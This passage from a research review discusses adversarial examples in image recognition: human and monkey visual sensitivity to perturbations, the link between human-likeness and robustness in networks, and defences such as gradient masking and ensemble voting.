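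In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) object that the experiment tested vision at its weakest. People were right only about 75% of the time without an attack, the classes in each pair were related, and the pictures extended well outside the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest. They accept that these choices were sensible for detecting a small effect, but not that the results are evidence about ordinary recognition.

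### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labelled an image. The images included collages of features, patterns like television static, handwritten digits, natural photographs and 3D objects. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people picked the machine's label well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and machines use, or can use, at least some of the same features to connect an image with a label.

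Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed data from a prominent paper on this question and ran five experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and machines than that paper had reported, and the agreement varied with the choice of images and the design of the experiment. People did not agree with the machines at all on images made by some well-known methods. An average over a hand-picked set of images is therefore weak evidence about adversarial images in general.

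Even strong agreement would not show that the images fool people. Someone can see only yellow and black stripes and still guess that a machine answered "school bus". The task measures how well people can predict a machine's errors, which they can do without making those errors themselves.

Forced choices can still be useful. Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue in *Can you hear me now?* that people often perceive more than they can report, so asking them to name a stimulus can understate what they share with machines. They used garbled recordings that a speech-recognition system accepts as commands but that nobody in an earlier study could transcribe. In five experiments with 100 recruits each, people could tell these recordings from the same ones played backwards, finish familiar phrases that the recordings began, and solve simple sums posed in them.

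This is a good reason not to conclude that people perceive nothing when they fail a naming test. It also limits what a forced choice can show, because that task is designed to detect faint traces, and a faint trace is a much smaller effect than a changed label.

### Unhurried viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and shrank the changes to between 2/255 and 16/255. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side until the participant chose one. Participants might be asked which version looked more like a cat, even if both plainly showed an omelette. The main object was the same in both versions, so it could not determine the answer. Each participant completed 104 trials online, including eight with an obvious answer to check attention.

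| Versions shown, with "cat" as the example | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

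The intervals in the last column cover all sizes of change together. Each design has a weakness that another makes up for. People might have chosen whichever version looked sharper in the cat-only design, and the more distorted picture with the mirrored control. The cat-and-truck design rules out both explanations, because the same people judged the same pairs for cat-likeness and truck-likeness, and their choices changed with the question.

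The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was detectable even at 2/255. At that size, people in the cat-and-truck design chose the predicted version 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to design the attack. People would score 52% if the perturbation determined their choice on 4% of trials and they guessed on the rest. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network.

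When people saw one of these images alone and had to name what it showed, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. The perturbations that bias people's comparisons therefore hardly change how they label an image, which is strong evidence that people and ordinary networks really do differ at standard budgets.

The result requires a small correction to Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which people do not use non-robust features. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, but that in people the main object normally overwhelms these patterns. If so, people do use some non-robust features, but give them very little weight.

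Their perturbations were probably more likely than most to influence people, though. They had to fool six networks together and keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted, which should favour patterns that many kinds of viewer can use. If the feature account is right, attacks like Nakkiran's, which fool only one network, should leave people's choices at the chance level of 50%.

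### How sensitive single neurons are

Recordings from monkeys give a less reassuring picture of biological vision. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They recorded from 21 sites in IT and improved their attack over six days:

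1. Take an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and connect its internal activity to the 21 sites, so that it predicts how strongly each site will respond to an image.
2. Use this model's gradients to find, for each site and image, the small change that should raise or lower the response most.
3. Show a monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each, and record the responses.
4. Retrain the model on the recordings and repeat the next day with new images.

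They define the sensitivity of site i as

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \left| r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

where r_i(x) is the site's response to image x and σ_i is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary images. Dividing by σ_i makes it possible to compare a neuron's firing rate with the activity of a unit in a network.

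The smallest change had an ℓ2 norm of 1, less than the 1.73 for turning a single pixel from black to white. When 50 people judged whether two briefly shown pictures were identical, they detected the smallest change with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

Changes this small still altered the responses in IT. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison understates the sites' sensitivity, because Guo and colleagues attacked the networks through their exact gradients but had to attack the brain through an imperfect model of it.

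Larger changes overrode the sites' preferences for particular kinds of object, which researchers often use to describe IT neurons. On average, a change with a norm of between 2.5 and 4 (the paper gives both figures) was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. At a norm of 10, the altered pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. The altered pictures usually did not look like members of the most preferred category.

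Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, since perception seems stable while the neurons underlying it do not. They suggest that recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage. The recordings cannot show which explanation is right, because each attack targeted only one site. A decision that draws on thousands of neurons can stay the same despite a large error in one of them, and an attacker who wanted to change it would have to alter the activity of many neurons in a coordinated way.

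### Changes designed with robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, looked for the missing effect on behaviour. Earlier studies had mostly used ordinary networks to design the changes to images, but Gaziv and colleagues used adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, whose internal activity more closely resembles that of the primate visual system. They showed 119 people recruited online each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and asked which of nine animals was in it. The changes had an ℓ2 norm of up to 30, a size at which random noise does not disturb human recognition.

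In one experiment, the attack only had to move the network's answer away from the original class. At a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had very little effect on people. But someone guessing among nine animals would be wrong 89% of the time, so we can't tell from the 90% figure alone whether people saw another animal or nothing recognisable.

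The other experiment is the best evidence that an attacker can select what people report. The researchers chose one of the eight remaining animals in advance and perturbed the picture towards it. People reported the chosen animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real picture of the chosen animal, with the same limit on how much the picture could change, had no such effect. The perturbation's success rate was 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when the starting image was pure noise.

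Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with networks in an unusually fair way. They could not use a person's gradients to design the image changes, so they tested the changes on a second robust network, trained separately from the one that had designed them. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted this second network. The gap between people and ordinary networks is far larger, so adversarial training closes much of it on this measure.

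The changes are large, which limits what can be concluded from them. Each picture has 150,528 values, so a change with an ℓ2 norm of 30, spread evenly, shifts each value by about 20/255. The largest change within the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value has a norm of about 6. Guo and colleagues, who include Lee and DiCarlo, had already pointed out that above 20 anyone can change what people see by pasting in an object, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their pineapple. Such changes were therefore expected to exist at a budget of 30. The new finding is that a robust network can design them automatically for most starting pictures and most target animals.

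It is also doubtful that these pictures fool anyone. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the answers do not seem to be mistakes made in haste. If a picture of a dog now contains enough of a frog for people to call it a frog, and human judgment sets the correct label, then a network that calls it a frog is right. People also could not answer "none of these", which probably raised the 60% somewhat. The experiment thus supports the view that large norm balls contain real changes of class, as the researchers who rated 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images had found for some of theirs. It gives no reason to think that people fail at a budget of 4/255.

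### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos describe what would count as people failing in the same way as a network. By changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, they could make a standard ResNet-50 label it "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile", as they chose. Their crocodile conjecture is that no change of this size will make people see a crocodile in the bananas, and more generally that no tiny change can make people see an arbitrary picture as an arbitrary other class.

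They also describe the experiment that would prove them wrong. People would look directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The ℓ∞ budget would be 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The experiments above each meet some of these conditions:

| | Change to each value | Viewing time | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | up to 32/255 | 63–71 ms, then noise | Two related classes | 4 to 9 points more errors than the control |
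| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | up to 2/255 | Unlimited | Which version looks more like a class | 52% in the predicted direction |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | about 20/255 if spread evenly | 200 ms | Nine animals | 60% report the chosen animal |
| Crocodile test | up to about 2.5/255 | At least 100–200 ms | Banana or crocodile | Most people would have to answer "crocodile" |

Veerabadran and colleagues stayed within the budget and the viewing time, but measured a slight preference between two pictures that kept their original class. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo changed the class people reported, but the ℓ2 norm of their change was almost eight times the maximum allowed in the crocodile test. None of these experiments combines a tiny change with a new label chosen by the attacker.

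Wichmann and Geirhos support the conjecture by arguing that people rely heavily on an object's outline to recognise it, and that a tiny change to each pixel cannot move an outline very far. This is plausible, and it fits the low error rate when people name a single attacked picture. But the argument covers only the cues that people are known to use, whereas an attack searches for weaknesses that nobody knows about. Before 2013, few people would have guessed that an invisible change could make a network mistake a bus for an ostrich. Wichmann and Geirhos themselves say that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

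### Why human vision has not faced a direct attack

PGD needs a gradient, which an experimenter cannot compute directly for a person. The experimenter could estimate it from people's answers by changing one pixel value at a time, but a single step on a picture with 150,528 values would take about 150,000 comparisons even if every answer were exact. Human answers are much noisier than that. Measuring a shift in a two-way choice to within about one percentage point takes about 2,500 trials, and people's answers also depend on what they have just seen. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, needs fewer queries, but it relies on the precise scores that a network returns with each answer.

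Every attack on people has therefore been a transfer attack, designed on a network and then tried on a person. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, in people as in networks. Elsayed and colleagues saw this problem in their own results. People with unlimited time may resist the attacks because human vision is fundamentally more robust, or because attacks designed on networks without feedback connections don't transfer to a brain that has time to use its feedback connections.

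Human scores on images designed to fool networks are therefore only upper bounds on human robustness, as Bartoldson and colleagues noted of their own figures, and nobody knows how far below them the true values lie.

The monkey recordings show how much a better model can change the estimate. For the smallest changes that Guo and colleagues tested, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and the sixth day, as the model learned from more recordings. The earlier attacks had missed much of the sensitivity that the neurons already had.

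Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended the method from single sites to small groups. In six experiments on three monkeys, they recorded responses to ordinary pictures from typically ten IT sites, fitted a model overnight, and the next day showed pictures altered to shift the group's activity in a chosen direction. The simplest goal was to raise one site's activity without changing the others. For more general directions, the typical shift was 2.7 times the normal spread of responses, about two and a half times as large as the unwanted shift in other directions. The altered pictures looked nearly the same as the originals to the researchers.

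An attack on a decision would need this kind of coordinated push, but ten sites are a minute part of IT, and the study measured neural activity, not what the monkeys recognised. The models ranked the directions fairly well by how much they would shift neural activity, but generally predicted larger shifts than the monkeys showed. An attack designed on such a model will use part of its allowed image change on weaknesses the brain lacks, and may miss some of the brain's actual weaknesses.

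Guo and colleagues propose running their daily loop on people, with labels in place of neural recordings. Researchers would fit a model to people's labels, attack the model, show people the resulting images and refit. Each round could reveal more human errors at a given budget. Even a long series of failed rounds would not prove the crocodile conjecture, because attacking a better model might still produce the image that earlier rounds missed.

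## Whether human-like models are robust, and robust models human-like

A network that sees much as people do would help experimenters design attacks on people. It might also be harder to fool, because people resist the tiny changes that defeat ordinary networks. Conversely, adversarial training forces a network to ignore changes that people ignore, which might make it more like people in other ways. Either of these two possibilities could be true without the other.

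### Brain and behaviour scores

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, examined whether more human-like networks are more robust, using 118 ImageNet networks. They took scores from Brain-Score, a public library with 106 tests of three kinds. Neural tests compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates. Behavioural tests compare its answers with people's. Engineering tests measure its performance on distorted or unusual pictures, so they don't strictly measure likeness. Hoak and colleagues averaged the scores within each kind and compared these averages with accuracy under AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

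| Average score | Budgets with a significant correlation | Most variance in robust accuracy explained |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | All three | 13% |
| Behavioural | 0.25/255 only | 7.1% |
| Engineering | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 | 27% |

Even the 13% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.36, so a network's average likeness to brains or people is a poor predictor of its robustness. Hoak and colleagues kept the attacks weak, with budgets no larger than a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, so that the networks' scores would spread out instead of all falling to zero. But weak attacks favor networks that were more accurate to begin with, which may explain part of the engineering result.

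Single tests varied far more than the averages. Many behavioural tests correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets. The tests with the strongest positive correlations fall into two groups:

- Two neural tests compare a network's activity with recordings from V1 and V2, early stages of the visual cortex, made while the animals looked at pictures of textures.
- Several cue-conflict tests use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They measure how often the network answers with the shape.

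A high cue-conflict score means that a network relies more on shape than on texture. The V1 and V2 tests measure how well a network matches neurons' responses to textures, not a preference for texture or shape. The paper's conclusion describes these best predictors as tests of a "preference for texture information over shape", which could wrongly suggest that networks that rely more on texture are more robust.

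The strongest of 106 correlations will also look stronger than it is, because luck helps determine which test ranks highest. Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven networks with a simulated primary visual cortex because AutoAttack could not run on them. These are among the networks most deliberately modelled on biology.

### The frequencies that people and networks use

Preference for shape is related to a simpler property, the spatial frequencies that a viewer relies on. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies matter to 14 people and 76 networks:

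1. Turn ImageNet photographs grey and reduce their contrast to 20%.
2. Add noise confined to one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide. (An octave is a doubling of frequency.)
3. Find how much noise in each band reduces accuracy to 50% when the viewer chooses among 16 categories.
4. Fit a bell curve to the seven results. Its width shows how wide a range of frequencies the viewer depends on.

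The width was 1.0 octave for people and between 2.3 and 6.0 octaves for the networks. Noise that people hardly notice when naming an object can therefore disrupt a network.

The width, centre and height of the curve together explained 51% of the variation in shape preference across all the networks. Those with narrower, more human-like curves relied more on shape. But in ten versions of ResNet-50, Subramanian and colleagues found that the curve became wider and less human-like as robust accuracy rose, the opposite of what we would expect if likeness to humans brought robustness. Because these versions differed only in how strong an attack they had faced in training, adversarial training must have caused the widening.

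The three properties explained 66% of the variation in robust accuracy among the adversarially trained networks, but three unrelated measurements fitted to ten networks would explain about a third by chance. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's curve might make it more robust. They did not test this, and among the networks whose robustness varied most in their data, narrower curves went with lower robustness.

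### Whether attacks change the parts people use

A network can withstand fairly large changes to a picture and still fail in ways that no person would. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) measured how large a change it took to fool each of 283 networks and where in the picture the change fell. They compared each attack with a ClickMe map, which shows the parts of a photograph that people find useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. They reasoned that an attack on those parts would also disturb people, so it would be easier to detect and less of a threat.

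Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet took larger changes to fool (rank correlation 0.70), but those changes matched the human maps less well (−0.53). For the most accurate network (89.57%), the average correlation between attack and map was −0.15, so the attack fell slightly more on parts that people consider unimportant. For MixNet-L (78.98%), the average correlation was 0.38.

The growing tolerance for large changes is the more doubtful of these findings. Each attack ran PGD for only three steps, which may overstate the tolerance. Linsley and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a much stronger attack, but only in a very small trial. Their claim that the most accurate network rivals adversarially trained ones needs a test with AutoAttack.

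They also trained 14 networks to be more human-like, using a method called the neural harmonizer. It computes an importance map from the network's own gradients and penalises the network when this map differs from the human one. The human maps covered nearly 200,000 photographs. Fooling a harmonised ResNet-50 took an average change of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonised network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Attacks on harmonised networks also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network.

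The better match is almost built into the study's design, because the method trains a network's gradients to follow ClickMe maps, PGD follows those gradients, and Linsley and colleagues scored the attacks against ClickMe maps. The gain in tolerance does not follow from the design in this way, but it depends on the three-step attack. The study shows only where the attacks fell, not whether people misread the attacked pictures.

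### Perceptually aligned gradients

A stronger test of the same idea comes from research that began by looking at the reverse link, from robustness to human-likeness. A gradient has one value for each pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture. For an ordinary network, the picture looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that for adversarially trained networks it shows features that people recognise, and researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned. Following an ordinary network's gradient to make a photograph more "dog" usually just makes the photograph grainy. Following a robust network's gradient makes dog-like features appear, and other experimenters used this method to make pictures that changed people's answers.

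Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found aligned gradients in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input. Adversarial training is therefore not the only method that produces them.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. From any photograph, some small changes stay on the surface, such as a slight turn of the dog's head, while most lead off it, such as faint static. Write f for a network's score for one class and u for a small random change. Then

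$$f(x+u) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot u$$

If u is normal noise with variance σ² in each value, the average squared change in the score is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise is restricted to directions that leave the surface, the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient in those directions. The share of the network's sensitivity that lies off the surface is therefore

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f\rVert^2}$$

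This is also the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-surface component. A gradient with a component of 4 along the surface and 3 off it has an off-surface share of 9/25, or 36%. For small changes, making a network insensitive to static is the same as making its gradient look like a realistic change to the picture.

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, yet the gradient keeps its component along the surface. Srinivas and colleagues explain that the network still has to classify real images, which differ from one another along the surface. It can lose its response to static with little effect on accuracy, but it needs its response to ears and tails. If it lost some of that response too, it would start to make invariance errors. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which have different effects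 on accuracy and on how the gradients look.

The equivalence has been proved, but its connection to human perception is a hypothesis. Srinivas and colleagues suppose that a gradient looks meaningful when it lies along the part of the surface that carries information about the class, which would include the bird but not the branch behind it. They tested this by comparing gradients with those of a diffusion model, not with human judgements.

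### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks on unattacked images only, but added a penalty on the angle between the network's gradient for each class and a target direction. Some of their targets were simple, such as the direction from the current picture towards one example of the class or towards the average of all its training images. The most refined target came from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to make a picture more realistic, either in general or as a member of class y. By Bayes' rule, the difference between these estimates is the direction that makes class y more probable:

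$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each target and tested it with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one example per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
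| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Networks trained without attacks became fairly robust, and a heavier penalty made them more so. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 43.53% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. This is the best evidence that giving a network a human-like property can make it robust, because the researchers changed the property themselves and tested the networks with a strong attack.

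It is less clear that the resemblance to human perception caused the gains in robustness. A person would hardly make a photograph more frog-like by moving it towards one arbitrary picture of a frog, yet training with this crude target direction produced more than half of the ℓ∞ gain and most of the ℓ2 gain. Constraining the gradients at all may matter more than making them meaningful. One way to test this would be to train with target directions that mean nothing to people.

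### Model metamers

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested which image changes a network ignores, whereas gradients show which ones it responds to. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph at some stage of a network. To make one, the researchers started from noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the activity matched. All later stages then match too, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. Groups of about 20 people tried to sort the metamers into 16 categories.

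The metamer test and the robustness test ask different things of a network. Take a photograph of a cat:

- To be robust, the network must answer "cat" for every image that people can't tell apart from the photograph.
- To pass the metamer test, people must answer "cat" for every image that the network can't tell apart from the photograph.

A network that answered "cat" to everything would be perfectly robust on pictures of cats, but its metamers would include pure noise.

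Metamers from the late stages of ordinary networks mostly looked like noise, and people classified them little better than by chance. This was true even for the two networks then ranked highest on a benchmark for predicting brain activity. Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognise, but training on random changes of the same size did not. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that recognise spoken words. For every network they tested, however, people recognised late-stage metamers less often than the original photographs or sounds.

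More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.73, but it came mainly from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of the AlexNet classifier were equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one far more often. That version had extra filters to prevent aliasing, the distortion that arises when a network shrinks an image without first smoothing it. Adversarial training makes networks more human-like in some way that the robustness score doesn't measure.

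Feather and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with altered textures, a method known to make networks rely more on shape and less on texture, but people found the resulting metamers just as hard to recognise. The cue-conflict tests that predicted robustness in Hoak and colleagues' study therefore measure only one kind of likeness to human perception.

When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Each network seems to be insensitive to some differences that people and other networks detect, and adversarial training reduces this insensitivity.

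### Controversial stimuli

If each robust network still has its own peculiarities, it should be possible to find pictures on which two of them confidently disagree. Reznik searched for such pictures using four adversarially trained ImageNet networks: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Their robust accuracies ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

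Each search took two networks, f₁ and f₂, and two classes, A and B, such as "lion" and "race car". The aim was a picture x that f₁ labels A and f₂ labels B, so the search minimised

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

which is close to zero only when both networks are nearly certain of their different answers. An earlier study of this kind by Golan and colleagues had adjusted pixels directly, and people often could not recognise anything in pictures that split two robust networks. Reznik instead adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates object-like pictures from a list of random numbers and a mixture of classes. An evolutionary algorithm kept the most successful inputs and varied them for up to 500 generations. Because it used no gradients, gradient masking could not affect it.

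The search produced 1,008 controversial stimuli, three for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, so every picture received ten judgements. For each picture, they chose between the two classes with no time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Comparison | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
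| Each of the four networks, on pictures designed to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same networks, on pictures designed to split two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all pictures | 67.3% on average |
| One other person, on all pictures | 81.3% on average |

For the first row, the majority of the other nine viewers matched a person's choice 85.0% of the time, so the noise ceiling is at least that high. Ambiguous pictures cannot explain the gap, because the four networks matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even where all ten people agreed, and 48.0% to 52.6% where people said they were certain. Taking the networks' confidence into account revealed a weak match with people for the two convolutional networks and no reliable match for the transformers.

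The 17 other networks were not used to create the pictures, so their scores give a fairer estimate for robust networks in general. The scores ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and did not correlate significantly with accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, clean accuracy or network size. The highest positive correlation was 0.147. With only 17 networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so these results do not rule out a relationship.

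### Why the design did not force scores near 50%

The two networks paired for each picture give opposite answers, so every human choice matches exactly one of them. If people agree with one network on 70% of a pair's pictures, they agree with the other on 30%. The average over all four networks therefore has to be 50% whatever people choose, and the four published scores do average 50.0%.

The individual scores could have differed. If one of the four networks drew its category boundaries where people do, people would choose its answer on most of the pictures that split it from another network, and it would score about 86%, near the noise ceiling. Each of the other three would score about 14% on the pictures that split it from the human-like network and an average of 50% on the rest, or about 38% overall. Reznik tested this with simulated participants whose choices followed one network's predictions,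 with enough randomness to match the disagreement among real people. That network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, whichever of the four it was.

In the real data, no network stood out. In each of the six pairs, people agreed with either network between 42.1% and 57.9% of the time. The experiment could have identified one human-like network among the four, but it could not have given all four a high score. If all four had matched people closely, it would have been hard to find pictures that people label consistently but two networks label differently.

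The pictures are also extreme cases, chosen because two networks disagree about them, and even the 67.3% was measured on them. A score near 50% shows that each network differs from people across large regions of image space, not that it disagrees with them about half of all photographs.

### What robust training leaves undecided

All of these networks resist attacks well by current standards. That is compatible with their disagreements with people, because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only inside small balls around the training images. Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images of different classes in Restricted ImageNet are 0.18 apart in ℓ∞ distance. On a straight line between those two images, training with a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016) constrains the answer only over the first 0.016 from each end, which leaves about 83% of the line unconstrained.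 Most pairs of images are further apart, so the unconstrained share is even larger.

Two networks can both do well under AutoAttack and still have different decision boundaries in the space between the perturbation balls around photographs, and neither boundary need match the one people would draw. Robust accuracy is measured near photographs, so it gives little information about where these boundaries lie. Controversial stimuli show where each network's boundary is because they lie outside the balls but still look like objects to people.

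Most of the positive findings come from comparing robust networks with ordinary ones, and the robust ones were closer to people. Golan and colleagues found this with controversial stimuli too. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified an MNIST or CIFAR-10 picture differently, people tended to side with the robust one. Reznik included no ordinary networks, so the results show that a large gap remained after adversarial training, but not whether the training improved agreement with people.

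Many positive findings also require only partial agreement. When a change designed on a robust network turns a dog into a frog for people as well, the network and the person share a direction in image space. They may still switch from "dog" to "frog" at different points along it, as suggested by the larger changes that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo needed to disrupt people. Searches for shared directions and searches for disagreements can therefore both succeed with the same network, because each needs to find only some examples.

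A different training objective might determine how a model classifies more of the undecided space. An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes, whereas a generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like and picks the class that best explains a new image. This gives it some basis for classifying images far from any training image. Reznik cites evidence that generative classifiers predicted people's choices better than ordinary ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but no one has tested whether they would draw more human-like boundaries on ImageNet.

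## How defences built on each view held up under attack

Each view of robustness suggests a way to defend a network against attack. Researchers who blame the mismatch with human vision can copy parts of the eye or brain, those who blame fragile features can suppress them, and those who blame a shortage of data can generate more. A defence is evidence for the view behind it only if its measured robustness is real.

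### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails when the gradient gives no useful direction. A defence that causes this without removing the adversarial examples is masking its gradients. Suppose a network rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before it classifies a picture. A value of 0.34 still rounds to 0.3 after a tiny change, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. But a change of 8/255, or about 0.031, raises the value to 0.371, which rounds to 0.4. The rounding stops PGD from finding this change but more than triples its effect on the pixel.

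One real case is the defended CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. Its layers keep only their largest activations and set the rest to zero, so its output jumps whenever the set of largest activations changes. The gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy more than either form of PGD. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, because an attacker who can use the gradient should do at least as well as one who can't. RobustBench now lists the network at 7.40%, after many more attempts with Square Attack. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack cut the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

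Another sign is accuracy that stays well above chance however large the perturbation budget. A large enough budget lets the attack turn any picture grey, so if accuracy is still above chance, the attack must be failing for some reason other than the network's robustness.

In an adaptive attack, the researcher works out which part of the defence blocks the search, then designs the attack to avoid it. Against the rounding network, the researcher could calculate the gradient as if the rounding were not there. No fixed set of attacks can avoid whatever blocks the search in every defence.

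Developers' evaluations of their own defences are weak evidence, because they have little reason to keep looking for a successful attack once the ones they tried have failed. They also choose among many versions of a defence during development, usually by keeping the one that does best against a standard attack. This selects for versions that merely obstruct that attack as much as for versions that make the network robust.

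### A defence modelled on eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* on the view that networks and people see differently. They point out that people classify an object from a stream of shifted and blurred versions of it, never from a single still frame. The shifts come from tiny involuntary eye movements called microsaccades, and the blur occurs because the image on the retina is sharp only near its centre.

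Their network receives something similar. The defence makes four copies of each CIFAR picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges them all to the same size. It shifts each copy by up to three pixels, adds random noise, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. The network then classifies the whole stack at once.

The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet-152 and attacked the final output with a budget of 8/255. When the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted a dog. Attacks on early layers also left the middle and late layers mostly unaffected. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore combined the layers' predictions by vote, so that an attacker has to fool many layers with one perturbation.

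Averaging the votes would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the others. To prevent this, they designed a voting rule called CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid:

1. From each voter's scores, subtract that voter's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score any voter now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median of the results, or the third-highest when the voters are layers of one network.
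4. Answer with the class that has the highest result.

In this example, an attacker has fooled one of three voters very strongly:

| | Dog, original score | Car, original score | Dog, after steps 1 and 2 | Car, after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Voter B | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Voter C, fooled | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |
| Average | 2.3 | 4.7 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −2 |

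The average gives "car" and CrossMax gives "dog". CrossMax helped even with ten separately trained networks that were all fragile, raising their joint robust accuracy from 4% to 22% against perturbations of up to 4/255.

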